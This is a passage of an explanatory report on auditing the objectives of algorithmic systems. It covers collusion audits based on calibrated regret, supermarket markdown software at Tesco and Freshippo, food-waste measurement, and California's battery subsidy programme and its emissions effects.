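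Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose to audit each seller separately. A seller that does the best it can for itself, given what everyone else is charging, is not colluding. They measure the shortfall with calibrated regret. For each price p that the seller used, the auditor finds the replacement price q that would have earned the most on the same occasions. The regret is the average of the extra profit,

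(q − c) × (sales at q) − (p − c) × (sales at p)

where c is the cost of supplying one unit. In the 20-pack shop the stock is already paid for, so c is zero if disposal is free. A program that charges £1.40 every ordinary day could earn 10p more at £1.50, so its regret is 10p a day. If it charges £1.00, its regret is £2.50. For a shop that puts some weight on waste, regret measures how much revenue it gives up.

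The auditor has to consider a separate replacement for each price the seller charged. A weaker measure, external regret, compares the seller's profit only with what the best single price would have earned. Hartline and colleagues give an example with two sellers whose competitive prices would be about 0.50 and 0.55. One always charges 0.66. The other can recognise buyers who are unwilling to pay much, and charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. No single price would have earned this second seller more, so it passes the weaker test. It fails the calibrated regret test because it would have earned more by charging 0.60 each time it charged 0.66. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) finds that algorithms whose calibrated regret vanishes are domination-avoiding, provided rewards differ by some minimum amount, but that algorithms meeting only the weaker standard may not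 be.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, set out an audit in four steps.

1. The auditor collects a log of the seller's prices, the resulting sales, and the probability with which the program chose each price.
2. The auditor uses the program's occasional experiments with other prices to estimate what those prices would have sold. For prices that the program had no chance of choosing, the auditor assumes the highest sales that the data allow, which counts against the seller.
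3. The auditor calculates the regret for every unit cost in a plausible range and keeps the lowest figure.
4. The auditor adds a margin for statistical error and passes the seller if the total is below a set limit.

The third step uses whichever plausible cost gives the seller the lowest regret. Hartline and colleagues tested the effect of this by simulating two sellers, with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, that used a common learning algorithm for a million rounds. The algorithms usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. At its true cost of 0.1, the first seller had an estimated regret of about 0.012 and would have failed an audit with a limit of 0.006. If the auditor considered a cost of 0.3 plausible, the estimated regret fell to about 0.003 and the seller passed. The same leniency would hide a shop's concern for waste, because an auditor who thought disposal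 might cost 20p a pack would find no regret at a price of £1.40.

A failed audit doesn't prove that a seller has a second aim. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that sellers can fail the test because their algorithms make statistical mistakes or have learned collusive strategies. Whether the seller would earn more at a lower or a higher price is a useful clue. A seller that would earn more by charging less may be colluding, while one that would earn more by charging more may be serving a social aim, building a customer base or using a bad forecast.

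The audit also needs a lot of data. Suppose an auditor wants to tell an average regret of 5p from one of 10p with 95% confidence. If the seller has six prices up to £1.50 and uses each at least a tenth of the time, the formula in Hartline and colleagues' theorem guarantees success after about 57 million rounds. Fewer rounds may be enough in practice, but Hartline and colleagues recommend the method mainly for online markets with very frequent sales. It is poorly suited to a supermarket that cuts the price of a sandwich three times a day.

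Economists need less data if they assume more about demand and costs. Duarte, Magnolfi and Roncoroni (2025), in *The Competitive Conduct of Consumer Cooperatives*, studied Italian supermarkets owned by their customers. Customer ownership should stop a shop from exploiting its market power, but managers may pursue other objectives if the owners do not supervise them closely. The researchers found no significant deviation from profit maximisation. This finding depends on their model of the market, and they could have missed a small concern for customers. It is still direct evidence that a supermarket's declared purpose need not affect its prices.

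Such tests can also indicate whose profit a price serves. *A Price-Regression Test of Collusive Conduct* (2025) compares several explanations for car prices. It rejects collusion and the idea that each brand maximises its own profit, and favours the explanation that parent companies maximise their brands' combined profit. Similarly, a markdown that looks too generous for one product might raise a shop's total profit if it brings in people who then buy other things.

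### Detecting a change with a frozen rule

An investigator can find out whether an operator has changed the balance between its aims by learning how the program used to make decisions and checking whether it still makes them the same way. This does not require knowing the weights before or after.

The investigator fits a rule to decisions made before the suspected change, so that it predicts the price from conditions such as stock, time to expiry and expected demand. The investigator leaves some of the old decisions out of the fitting and tests the rule on them to see how large its errors normally are. The investigator then applies the same rule to the new decisions. If the errors are now larger than usual and mostly in one direction, something about the program has changed.

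Controlling for demand matters because a change in demand can completely hide a change in the weights. Suppose the 20-pack shop doubles its weight on waste from £0.20 to £0.40 just as demand rises from 30 − 10p to 32 − 10p. The price stays at £1.40, so a chart of average prices shows no change. But the old rule, a/20 − £0.10, predicts £1.50 at the new level of demand (a = 32), and the £0.10 gap between the predicted and actual prices reveals the new weighting.

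A bad forecast could produce the same gap. Days with little stock can help tell the two causes apart, because the weight doesn't affect prices on those days. With 12 packs and a forecast of 30 − 10p, the program charges £1.80 whatever w is. If the forecast falls by two sales at every price, it charges £1.60. So if prices have shifted on well-stocked days but not on days with 12 packs, a new weight is the likelier cause. This reasoning fails if the forecast has changed only for well-stocked days.

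The method can miss real changes. A shop that raises its weight from 12p to 28p will still charge £1.40 on ordinary days, and the investigator will see a difference only on days when demand puts the two weights on opposite sides of a threshold.

Freezing the old decision rule can also raise false alarms. Cao and colleagues quote the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that the best decision rule changes with the conditions the decision-maker faces. If a discount store opens next door and customers become more sensitive to price, a program with the same objective will start to price differently, and the frozen rule will no longer predict its prices. The investigator should therefore compare only days whose conditions also occurred in the old period. An investigator with a good estimate of the old objective can instead hold that objective fixed and work out which prices would best meet it in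 the new conditions.

### Which kind of access helps most

The right to submit test cases is the most useful for measuring the current weight, because an investigator can create the necessary conditions instead of waiting for them. With a stock of 20, the investigator could submit forecasts of 31 − 10p, 31.1 − 10p, 31.2 − 10p and so on, and see when the price moves from £1.40 to £1.50. If the price changes between 31.4 and 31.5, w is between 24p and 25p. Data from years of ordinary days would have narrowed w only to between 10p and 30p.

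The investigator also needs to know the constraints to tell whether a price came from the weight or from a floor. The test measures the weight and the disposal cost together unless the investigator can set the disposal cost separately. Even then, an operator that had expressed its concern for waste by entering a higher disposal cost would appear to have none.

The forecasts a program used at the time are more useful than test cases for detecting a past change in its objective, unless the operator has kept a working copy of the old program. With those forecasts, an investigator can directly rule out a change in expected demand. Without them, the best substitute is to compare decisions made under different conditions, but an outsider has to rely on whatever variation the market provides.

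Hartline and colleagues are sceptical of using test cases to detect collusion. A pricing program may take so many inputs that an investigator can try only a tiny fraction of the combinations and may miss the ones that matter. They also cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning that a company can hide bad behaviour from a test. An investigator can make hiding it harder by submitting the inputs from real past decisions and checking that the program returns the prices customers paid.

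## Markdown systems in shops: company reports and independent studies

Outsiders who cannot submit test cases to a markdown system have to start with what its builders have published. Engineers at Tesco and Alibaba have described systems used in real shops, and economists have studied the same kind of pricing with data from other grocers.

### Tesco's system, from forecast to shelf

Tesco's data scientists built their system in three stages. First, a forecasting model estimates how many items will sell at each possible price. This was hard because Tesco had typically made similar reductions in similar circumstances, so its records held few examples of other reductions. The team chose models with strong built-in assumptions about how customers respond to price, so it could predict sales at discounts that no store had tried. Selling the last few packs may take an unusually deep discount, where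 predictions depend more on the assumptions than on the data.

An optimiser then picks a series of discounts. Fresh food gets three, seasonal food two, and clothing and electronics up to four, each of which can last for weeks. Planning the discounts together allows the first to be small, because a deeper one can follow if the stock doesn't sell.

The third stage delivers the discounts to the shop. For clothing, general merchandise and seasonal food, the optimiser runs overnight and suggests reductions to merchandisers, who decide. Staff marking down fresh food need an answer immediately, so Tesco calculates discounts in advance for a wide range of products and trading conditions, and staff look up the one that applies.

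Those precomputed answers would be valuable to an auditor because they record what the system would do in each situation. An auditor with the answers from two dates could compare the discounts for the same case. A difference would not prove that Tesco had changed the weight on waste, since a new demand forecast would also alter the answers. But the auditor could see the change in the rule directly, without having to infer it from prices in shops.

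### What Tesco's figures leave open

Tesco's team reports headline results of a 5% cut in fresh food waste and revenue gains of 1.5% to 13%, but does not say what these were compared with. It also does not give the weight, say which constraints it tuned to favour less waste over revenue in fresh food, or say whether that setting stayed in place afterwards.

The missing comparison is most likely with Tesco's old fixed reductions. It matters because, if those reductions were badly chosen, software that ignored waste could have beaten them on both measures.

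The revenue figure for fresh food also covers only "reduced-to-clear" items, so it doesn't account for any full-price sales lost to the discounts. Tesco's markdown revenue could therefore have risen while its total revenue fell.

The team does not split the 1.5% to 13% range by product line either. A small gain in fresh food and a large one in Easter eggs would fit the statement that Tesco gave up some revenue to save fresh food, but other differences between the products could also explain the gap.

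Without the formula, readers cannot tell whether the score that the optimiser maximises includes waste, or whether only the constraints limit waste. Tesco first lists its objectives as clearing stock by a date, increasing revenue and reducing operating costs. But the team also writes that its strategy should increase revenue and, "most importantly, decrease waste", and it names both as aims of the optimiser. A trade article, IT Supply Chain's *How Operational Research became a supply chain game changer for Tesco*, describes the optimisation step as maximising revenue alone.

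### Freshippo's formula

Alibaba's engineers did publish their formula. Freshippo is Alibaba's grocery business, which combines physical stores with online ordering. Hua, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Markdowns in E-Commerce Fresh Retail*, give an objective that has the same form as the markdown score for the 20-pack shop:

score = revenue from discounted sales − w × (items left unsold)

The program adds this up over every store in a region and every day until the stock expires. It must use one discount for the whole region because Freshippo wants to avoid charging different prices for the same product in different stores. The weight w can differ from store to store. Hua and colleagues call it "the weight of waste loss" and require it to be above zero, but never give its value. They also describe discarded stock as an economic loss, so the weight might represent the money a store loses by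 throwing food away, a wish to avoid waste for its own sake, or both.

Freshippo's inventory system selects the products that need a markdown. Operations staff supply a sales target and the highest and lowest prices allowed, so they can change the balance without changing w.

For many products, those limits may matter more than the weight. The demand model assumes that a 1% price cut always raises sales of a given product by the same percentage. If that percentage is 2%, every cut increases revenue as well as sales. In a single store with predictable demand, the program would then keep cutting until all the stock was forecast to sell or the price reached the lowest allowed, whether the weight on waste was zero or very large. If it is only 0.5%, every cut reduces revenue, and whether the program cuts the price at all depends on the weight. The program accounts for uncertainty in real demand,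 so the weight also has some influence when cuts increase revenue. Hua and colleagues don't report how many products fall into each group.

The program also updates its estimates of how customers respond to price with each day's sales. It gives older sales steadily less weight, so a sale two weeks old counts about half as much as a new one. Freshippo's prices can therefore drift for months even if no one changes the objective.

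### A randomised test against Freshippo's staff

Freshippo tested the program for about two months in four regions. It randomly assigned products that needed a markdown either to the program or to staff, who chose discounts such as 30% or 50% based on experience.

| | Staff | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Sold at full price (share of target stock) | 34.25% | 38.92% |
| Sold at a discount (share of target stock) | 46.68% | 53.20% |
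| Left unsold (share of target stock) | 19.07% | 7.88% |
| Value of discounted sales relative to full-price sales | 101.49% | 118.63% |

This is a rare field experiment that bears on both aims, and the program did better on each. But the groups may not have been equal to begin with, because the program's products also sold better at full price, which a better choice of discount should not cause. Of the stock that remained after full-price sales, the program sold 87% and staff sold 71%, so the difference in full-price sales does not explain the whole gap. However, products that sell well at full price may also sell well at a discount. Hua and colleagues report neither the number of products in the test nor a margin of error.

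The table's figures also imply that staff took about 26% off on average and the program about 13%, if the products sold at full price and at a discount had similar list prices. The program would then have left less unsold while charging more. This suggests a better match between discounts and products, or chance, and gives no sign that Freshippo gave up revenue to reduce waste.

The experiment compared software with people, so it cannot show what the waste term contributed. To measure that, Freshippo would have needed another group of products priced by the same program with w set to zero.

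### Other retailers and their suppliers

Few other retailers have published as much. Walmart's engineers list the aims of their clearance system in *A Multiobjective Optimization for Clearance in Walmart Brick-and-Mortar Stores*, and reducing waste is not one of them.

Albert Heijn, a Dutch supermarket chain, has described its discounts but not the rule that sets them. In October 2022 it replaced its 35% stickers with electronic discounts of 25%, 40% and 70% on fresh products near their expiry date, according to Vakblad Voedingsindustrie's *Dynamic discounting reduces food waste* (2022). In May 2026 the chain introduced bread discounts that grow during the day and began using AI to predict how much bread each store should bake. Vakblad Voedingsindustrie's *Albert Heijn deploys AI to reduce bread waste* (2026) reports that the company expects the two changes together to prevent more than 2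 million kilograms of waste a year. Even if that forecast proves right, the total won't separate the effect of the discounts from the effect of baking less.

Companies that sell markdown software tend to present waste and profit as one problem. Upshop tells supermarkets that they lose the full retail price of any product they discard. This overstates the loss, since a sandwich an hour before it expires would probably not have sold at full price. Pilot shops using Wasteless, a vendor that began in Madrid in 2017, cut waste by 32.8% and increased revenue by 6.3%, according to FoodPrint's *Can Dynamic Pricing Reduce Food Waste in Supermarkets?*. Those figures are best treated as advertising until someone outside the company checks how it chose the shops and what it compared them with.

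The consultancy LTPlabs gives slightly more detail about how its clients decide. LTPlabs (2024) says managers at a large Portuguese food retailer can set a different strategy for each product. One retailer may therefore balance waste against revenue in many ways at once, which a single published weight would not describe. The stated purpose of a later project on loose fruit and vegetables was to reduce waste, but the model LTPlabs (2026) built also tested whether a markdown at a given hour would have "a positive business impact".

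Retailers disagree about whether markdowns pay. ESM Magazine reports that Jumbo in the Netherlands and Publix in the United States discount every day and discourage markdowns, unlike Tesco and Albert Heijn. Haijema and colleagues cite interviews with 19 retailers around the world, in which even the most advanced were still experimenting with ways to balance profit against waste. Some of the discounts shoppers see are therefore trials, so an investigator can't assume that each one reflects a settled choice.

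### Bread at 97 Pick 'n Save stores

Robert Sanders, an economist at the University of California San Diego, studied what a grocer would do if it started to vary its prices. His paper, *Dynamic pricing and organic waste bans*, appeared in *Marketing Science* in 2024. He used data on artisanal bread from Pick 'n Save, a grocery chain in the American Midwest that did not use dynamic pricing. The data included prices, quantities, production costs, shelf lives and the minute at which customers arrived, according to UC San Diego's *Dynamic Pricing Superior to Organic Waste Bans in Preventing Climate Change*. Sanders estimated stock and waste from the sales data, the shelf lives and interviews with employees about how the stores produced their bread.

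He then built a model of a retailer that must decide how much to stock before knowing how much will sell. According to Haijema and colleagues, the simulated retailer could set prices based on the day, the hour, and the number of fresh and older loaves on the shelf. The simulated customers took the oldest loaves first, whereas some real shoppers look for the freshest.

Across the 97 stores with a bakery, dynamic pricing reduced waste by 21% on average and raised gross margins by 3%. Sanders compared this with a ban on sending organic waste to landfill, which he modeled as a rise in disposal costs from $32 to $320 a ton. Under the ban, waste fell by only 4% and gross margins by about 1%.

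In the simulation, the disposal charge acts as a weight on waste. A tenfold increase raises the charge for a one-pound loaf from 1.6 cents to 16 cents. Sanders concludes that waste barely responds to the cost of disposal, but his result covers charges only up to about 16 cents a loaf. A supermarket that valued a saved loaf at a dollar could behave quite differently. In a study of actual bans, Sanders and two colleagues found that only Massachusetts, among the first five American states to adopt a food waste ban, had reduced landfill waste, according to the publication list of Sanders (2026).

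The 21% is a prediction for stores that never used these prices, and it depends on how well Sanders estimated customers' response to price from ordinary sales data. He has since co-written a working paper titled *Observational price variation in scanner data cannot reproduce experimental price elasticities*. An elasticity is the percentage by which sales change when the price changes by 1%. If the finding applies to bread, the true reduction in waste could be well above or below 21%. Tesco and Freshippo also estimated demand from past sales, but Freshippo then tested its prices in stores.

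### Where the waste figures come from

Good measurements of waste inside shops are scarce. *Multiplicity in Product Expiration Dates and Food Waste in Grocery Retail Stores* used one grocer's records, which included 15.3 million sales of products that keep for 3 to 14 days. The ratio of expired to sold stock, calculated for each product, store and week, averaged 23%. Between 25% and 52% of the expired stock was due to packs with different dates being on the shelf together, because shoppers tend to take the newer ones. Marking down the older packs addresses that problem directly. To prevent the rest of the waste, the shop would have to order less or find more buyers.

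The 23% figure is much higher than the 1.7% that Haijema and colleagues cite for Dutch supermarkets in 2020, but the Dutch figure covers all kinds of food, and bread and pastry reached 7.7%. An average over products and weeks can also give a slow seller that mostly expires as much weight as a popular product. A company that reports a percentage cut in waste should therefore say which products it included and how it calculated the average. Wageningen University & Research runs an annual monitor of Dutch supermarket waste that covers about 90% of the market, but the retailers supply the data themselves.

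None of these measures includes food wasted at home, so a program that counts only unsold items treats a loaf as saved even if the customer later throws it away. Yang and Yu (2026), in *Too Good To Go*, model shops that sell their leftovers in surprise bags. In their model, the bags eliminate waste in the shop and bring it the highest profit, but they also lead to the most waste by consumers. Evidence from ordinary promotions is more encouraging. In *Does Cash Really Mean Trash?*, van Lin, Aydinli and colleagues (2020) combined purchase records with a survey on eight perishable foods. Households that bought the food on promotion did not waste it, and they reported eating more of it and taking more care to preserve it, for example by freezing it. However, those promotions were straight discounts and multibuys, and a pack marked down on its last day leaves much less time to eat or freeze it.

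### Electronic shelf labels

Many shops cannot vary prices as finely as these models assume. Staff have to print and attach paper labels, and ordinary barcodes contain no expiry date, so a shop's records may not show how much old stock is on the shelf.

Chehrazi, Sanders and Stamatopoulos (2025), in *Inventory Information Frictions Explain Price Rigidity in Perishable Groceries*, argue that missing information about stock matters more than the labour of changing prices. In one of the two pilots they studied, a British grocer installed electronic shelf labels, which staff can update from a tablet, and changed prices 54% more often. In the other, a grocer in the European Union installed the labels together with barcodes that include expiry dates, and changed prices 853% more often. The pilots were in different companies and countries, so the barcodes may not explain the whole difference. Still,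 a shop that leaves old food at full price may not know that it is old, and an outsider could mistake this for indifference to waste.

We cannot tell from frequent price changes how much food the shops saved, but Ioannis Stamatopoulos, one of the researchers, writes in his essay *Digital Shelf Labels* that electronic labels combined with inventory tracking "can nearly eliminate food waste". He also says in Texas McCombs' *Digital Labels Can Help Grocers Waste Less Food* that stores with better markdowns can order more. He meant this as a benefit, but larger orders could undo some of the reduction in waste.

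American politicians have worried that shops would use the labels for the opposite purpose, raising prices when demand is high. Sanders, Stamatopoulos and Robert Bray looked for this in more than 180 million product-level observations from 114 stores in four states. The stores adopted electronic labels between October 2022 and mid-2024. The researchers counted brief price rises that had no other explanation. The share of products affected rose by 0.0006 percentage points after the labels arrived, from one in 20,000 to roughly one in 18,000, according to UC San Diego's *New Research Debunks Fears of Supermarket Surge Pricing with Electronic Shelf Labels*. Most short-term price changes came from manufacturers' promotions, and prices moved together across the chain.

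This is good evidence that these stores did not imitate Uber's surge pricing. It does not rule out slower changes, since a price that rose and stayed up would not count as a brief rise. Cesar Aguilar, an Arizona legislator who proposed a ban on the labels, is more concerned about what shops could do in future. He told the Associated Press, in a story Newsday carried, that grocers study when people shop most and could change prices from day to day. RetailWire's *Dynamic pricing* reports that Kroger and Whole Foods have said they don't use the labels for dynamic pricing, and that Walmart declined to comment.

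Stamatopoulos thinks surge pricing would be irrational for a grocer, because grocers set prices to keep customers coming back rather than to earn the most from a single visit. If he is right, the same motive could also lead grocers to offer generous markdowns, even if they had no concern for waste.

### Is less waste a by-product of revenue?

Supermarkets may reduce waste only because wasted food earns nothing, and much of the evidence fits that view. In Sanders's simulation, a grocer that maximised only profit still wasted 21% less. The profit-maximising retailer that Haijema and colleagues modelled also wasted less once it could vary its discounts. At Freshippo, the program seems to have sold more with smaller discounts. Each improvement can be explained without assuming that the retailer gave any weight to reducing waste itself.

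However, Sanders also found that Pick 'n Save stocked its shelves more fully where its margins were higher, and threw away more bread as a result. Some waste was profitable because an empty shelf would have cost the chain more in lost sales, so a retailer interested only in profit has no reason to prevent that waste.

To separate the two explanations, an investigator must check whether the shop repeatedly charges less than the price that would bring in the most revenue. Tesco's statement about fresh food implies that it does. The team's forecasts already produce curves of expected revenue and waste at each price, and its article includes an example. Tesco could publish how far its chosen prices are below the price with the highest expected revenue. This would show the software's objective, even if the forecasts were wrong.

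A trial in shops could measure the revenue that Tesco gives up. Half the shops would use the system's price and the other half a slightly higher one. If the shops with the higher price consistently earned more and wasted more, Tesco would be giving up money to save food. The trial would have to count sales across the whole shop, because some customers buy reduced packs instead of full-price ones. It would also have to subtract the costs of disposal and relabelling, and run long enough to show whether smaller discounts drove customers away. It should cover many products, because a chain that offers only 25%, 40% and 70% off will often miss the best price by accident, but those misses should fall on both sides of it.

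A small sacrifice of revenue would be hard to detect. In the 20-pack shop, charging £1.40 instead of £1.50 loses 10p a day out of £22.50. If daily revenue from the product typically varies by 25% around its average, a trial would need about 50,000 shop-days at each price to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss. Tesco, with more than 2,700 stores, could run that trial in a little over five weeks, but an independent researcher working with a few dozen shops could not. At £1.00, the loss is £2.50 a day, and about 80 shop-days at each price would be enough.

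## Batteries subsidised to cut emissions and run to cut bills

California's Self-Generation Incentive Program helps homes and businesses pay for batteries. The state set it up in 2001 to ease electricity shortages at peak times, and a 2009 law shifted its focus to greenhouse gas emissions. Outside evaluators check the programme using metered records of when batteries charged and discharged, whereas supermarkets choose what to publish about their markdowns.

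Early evaluations found that the batteries raised emissions. Itron's *2016 SGIP Advanced Energy Storage Impact Evaluation* (2017) estimated that batteries at businesses and other non-residential sites, which made up 96% of the programme's capacity, added 726 metric tons of carbon dioxide in 2016. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Approving Greenhouse Gas Emission Reduction Requirements* (2019) reported that non-residential batteries added about 1,436 tons in 2017 and home batteries another 116. In Itron's simulations, the 2016 batteries could have cut emissions by 18,804 tons if their software had run them for that purpose.

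### How a battery can raise emissions

A battery does not generate electricity. When it charges, some power station has to produce more, and when it discharges, some power station can produce less. Its effect on emissions therefore depends on marginal emissions at those two times:

change in emissions = energy charged × marginal emissions while charging − energy discharged × marginal emissions while discharging

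A battery also loses energy. Itron found that large systems, of 30 kilowatts (kW) or more, returned 74% of the electricity they took in. Smaller ones returned 44%, largely because their cooling and electronics drew power even when the batteries were idle. At 74%, a battery has to take in 135 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to deliver 100. Suppose it delivers them in the evening, when each kWh avoids 0.45 kg of carbon dioxide. The marginal emissions below are illustrative.

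| When the battery charges | Marginal emissions while charging | Added by charging | Avoided by discharging | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight, from gas | 0.40 kg per kWh | 54 kg | 45 kg | +9 kg |
| Midday, partly from solar | 0.20 kg per kWh | 27 kg | 45 kg | −18 kg |
| Midday, from surplus solar | 0 | 0 kg | 45 kg | −45 kg |

In 2016 the large batteries charged mostly between 10 p.m. and 2 a.m., because electricity was cheap at night. Tariffs at the time typically set their highest prices from around noon. Solar power was already pushing the grid's most strained hours into the evening, but customers could earn as much by discharging at noon as during those hours.

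Most business customers also paid a demand charge, a monthly fee based on their highest power use. Suppose the fee is $20 per kW and a factory's use would briefly reach 100 kW. A battery that keeps it to 90 kW saves $200 that month. Using the same battery to move 10 kWh a day from an expensive hour to one 10 cents per kWh cheaper would save about $30 a month, before losses. Software that minimises the bill will therefore put preventing spikes first, and it will recharge the battery quickly for the next one, however dirty the power is at that moment.

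The smaller batteries behaved this way. They charged and discharged by similar amounts throughout the day, which raised their owners' energy charges but cut their demand charges by more. In the hour when demand on California's main grid peaked in 2016, they took more power from the grid than they supplied.

Customers on different tariffs used their batteries at different times. Among large batteries served by the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), nine belonged to customers who paid no demand charge. In June, these nine discharged most in the hour after noon, when the peak price began, averaging 26% of their rated capacity. Batteries whose owners paid demand charges averaged 5% in that hour and discharged most around 5 p.m. Nine is a small sample, but their timing closely matches the tariff. Software that followed emissions would probably not have treated the two groups so differently,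 because marginal emissions depend on the grid and not on a customer's tariff.

Itron also simulated the best possible schedule for each of three objectives. Minimising bills would have saved customers $4.9 million in 2016 but raised emissions by 1,419 tons. Minimising emissions would have cut them by 18,804 tons but raised bills by $28.4 million. Switching fully from the first schedule to the second would have cost customers about $1.65 per kilogram of emissions avoided, although the initial reductions would have been much cheaper than the final ones.

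### The 2019 repair

In 2012 the California Public Utilities Commission set a minimum efficiency for subsidised batteries. It implicitly assumed that retail electricity prices would lead owners to charge when emissions were low and discharge when they were high. But an efficient battery can still raise emissions if it charges at the wrong time. In late 2018 the state passed a law requiring the commission to ensure that subsidised batteries reduced emissions.

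In 2019, the California Public Utilities Commission ordered a public signal that estimates marginal emissions in each region every five minutes. The estimate is based on the wholesale price of electricity. For given gas and carbon permit prices, a higher electricity price implies that a less efficient gas plant is meeting the last unit of demand, so marginal emissions are higher. If the price is too low to cover fuel costs, the calculation sets marginal emissions to zero, on the assumption that the last unit is renewable.

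Tesla wanted the commission to judge batteries against a forecast made up to 72 hours ahead, arguing that operators should answer only for information they could be expected to have. WattTime, which now supplies the signal, opposed even an hour-ahead forecast. It argued that operators able to react in real time would have a reason to follow the less accurate forecast even when they knew this would increase emissions. The commission chose the five-minute signal. Evaluators have since used WattTime's signal too, so a battery that follows it will score well even when its emissions estimate is wrong.

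Commercial batteries whose owners applied for the subsidy from April 2020 onward must cut emissions each year by at least 5 kg for every kWh they can store. Owners receive half of the subsidy at the start and the rest over five years. They lose $1 of a year's payment for each kilogram by which they miss that year's target. By the staff's figures, an owner whose battery cut emissions by 4 kg per kWh would lose about 3% of the year's payment. An owner whose battery increased emissions would still receive something unless the increase reached 30 kg per kWh.

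The deduction gives each kilogram of avoided emissions a weight of $1 up to the target and zero beyond it. Software that minimises its owner's costs should therefore give up as much as $1 of bill savings to avoid a kilogram of emissions until it reaches the target of 5 kg per kWh, and then ignore emissions. Several storage companies and trade groups wanted the target set at zero, and some objected that $1 per kilogram, or $1,000 a ton, was far above carbon prices used elsewhere. PG&E wanted a target of 10 kg, since modelling had produced an average cut of 8.1 kg. The commission kept 5 kg and $1. In half of the staff's model runs, batteries could reach 5 kg without significantly reducing bill savings, so meeting the target mostly meant making reductions that cost customers little.

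For new home batteries, the commission relied on prices. If one was available, owners had to join a tariff with a peak period starting at 4 p.m. or later and a summer peak price at least 1.69 times the off-peak price. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Granting Petition for Modification of Decision 19-08-001* (2020) explains that this ratio was necessary to ensure that customers who optimise for bill savings also reduce emissions. The rule gives emissions more weight by changing the software's price inputs. The software can still minimise the bill, but the cheapest schedule is now a cleaner one.

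An operator could also add its own weight on emissions. Suppose it set an internal carbon charge of $1 per ton in its software, a thousandth of the regulator's deduction. If power at noon causes 0.4 kg less carbon dioxide per kWh than power at midnight, the charge gives noon an advantage of only 0.04 cents per kWh, too little to outweigh any real price difference. It can still affect the schedule, because many tariffs charge the same price for hours at a time. The bill is the same whichever of those hours the software picks, so even a tiny weight can decide between them.

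### From increases to reductions

The programme's batteries have reduced emissions every year since 2020. Utility Dive reports that the cut grew from 2.3 kg per kWh of capacity in 2020 to 9.8 kg in 2022, citing Brian McAuley of Verdant Associates, which now evaluates the programme. The firm's *2024 SGIP Impact Evaluation* (2026) puts the cut for 2024 at 14 kg per kWh, or 28,433 tons in total. Home batteries cut 18.8 kg per kWh and commercial ones 9.6 kg, about twice their 2023 figure.

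These averages do not show how much any particular battery improved, because the mix of batteries changed too. Home batteries made up less than 4% of the programme's capacity in 2016 and about half by the end of 2022. McAuley's slides in the Clean Energy States Alliance's *Energy Storage for Greenhouse Gas Emissions Reduction* (2024) show that home batteries had been reducing emissions since 2019, while commercial ones first did so in the 2021–2022 evaluation. The average would therefore have improved as more homes joined, even if no owner had changed how their battery ran.

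Changes in the grid also affect the results. Verdant Associates attribute some of the 2024 improvement in the programme's generators, such as fuel cells and gas turbines, to higher marginal grid emissions than in 2023. Higher marginal emissions in the evening would also increase the benefit of discharging a battery at that time.

### Actual use compared with three ideals

Verdant also simulated how much better home batteries could have done in 2022 on the best schedule for minimising emissions, the utility's costs or the customer's bill. The figures, reported by Utility Dive, are annual and per kWh of battery capacity. A dash means the article gives no figure.

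| How the battery is run | Emissions avoided | Utility costs avoided | Customer's bill savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| To minimise emissions | 56 kg | $48 | $13 |
| To minimise utility costs | 54 kg | $108 | $14 |
| To minimise the bill | 29 kg | – | $21 |
| As owners actually ran it | 16 kg | $26 | – |

The Clean Energy States Alliance slides give slightly different figures, 54 kg for the emissions ideal and 17 kg for actual use, but the gap is still about threefold.

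This comparison is a practical way to look for a revealed objective. Verdant tested only three objectives, each on its own, but it used metered data on what each customer's battery could have done.

The emissions column doesn't show which objective the batteries served. They actually avoided 16 kg, which is closest to the result of minimising bills, but software that tried to minimise emissions and did it badly could also have avoided 16 kg. The column also doesn't distinguish minimising emissions from minimising utility costs, because ideal operation for either objective avoids almost the same amount of emissions, though the costs avoided differ greatly.

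The timing of charging and discharging is a better guide to what home batteries are run for. In its 2024 simulations, Verdant Associates found that, of three schedules, the one for minimising bills was most like actual use. In both, batteries discharged mostly between 4 and 9 p.m. and followed much the same daily pattern all year. The schedules for minimising emissions or utility costs changed considerably from month to month, and either would have saved customers less on their bills than actual use did.

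Most home batteries in Verdant's 2024 sample were not saving their owners as much as they could. 62% ran in self-consumption mode, which stores the home's spare solar power and releases it whenever the household would otherwise buy from the grid, whatever the price at that hour. These batteries saved about $7 a year per kWh of capacity, compared with about $22 for the 25% that discharged mainly during expensive hours. The other 13% were kept full in case of a power cut or rarely used, and they slightly raised their owners' bills.

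Self-consumption can save much more under a different tariff. *Private vs. public value of U.S. residential battery storage* (Forrester, Barbose and Miller, 2022) used metered data from 1,800 customers of six American utilities and found that batteries run solely for self-consumption saved up to $20–30 per kWh of capacity a year but provided almost no value to the grid. The difference is probably due partly to what households are paid for exported solar power. Verdant's bill calculations credited exports at the full retail price, so a Californian household that stored its spare midday power instead of selling it gained only the difference between the midday and evening prices. Where a utility pays little for exports, storing the power can be the cheapest choice. An investigator would therefore need to know a battery's tariff, as well as how it ran, to tell whether its software was minimising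 the bill.

Owners also value having power during an outage, which none of the three objectives includes. Verdant allowed for this by making its simulated home batteries keep at least 35% of their charge. Real home batteries paired with solar panels discharged only about 43% of their capacity on a summer weekday. Batteries enrolled in a programme that calls on customers when the grid is short of power averaged 40% on ordinary days and 65% on days with a call, so their owners were evidently willing to use more of the battery when they had a specific reason.

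Some of the shortfall is unrelated to owners' aims. The simulated schedules assumed perfect knowledge of future household demand and solar output, which real software has to forecast. Frequent deep discharge can also shorten a battery's life.

### What caused the improvement

McAuley credits the fall in emissions to tariffs with larger price differences, minimum cycling requirements, changes to how the batteries were set to operate, demand response programmes and the public emissions signal. No one has run an experiment to separate their effects, but the evaluations provide some clues.

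The $1 deduction cannot explain the results for homes, because it applies only to commercial batteries. Home batteries were also reducing emissions by an average of 4 kg per kWh in 2019, before the new rules took effect. The deduction and the signal may have made more difference to businesses. In 2022, commercial batteries without solar panels raised emissions by 1 kg per kWh on average, but those installed in 2021 and 2022 reduced them. By 2024, the whole group was reducing emissions by 6 kg per kWh. Solar charging cannot explain that change, but newer batteries could discharge for longer and had better-targeted schedules, which may also have contributed.

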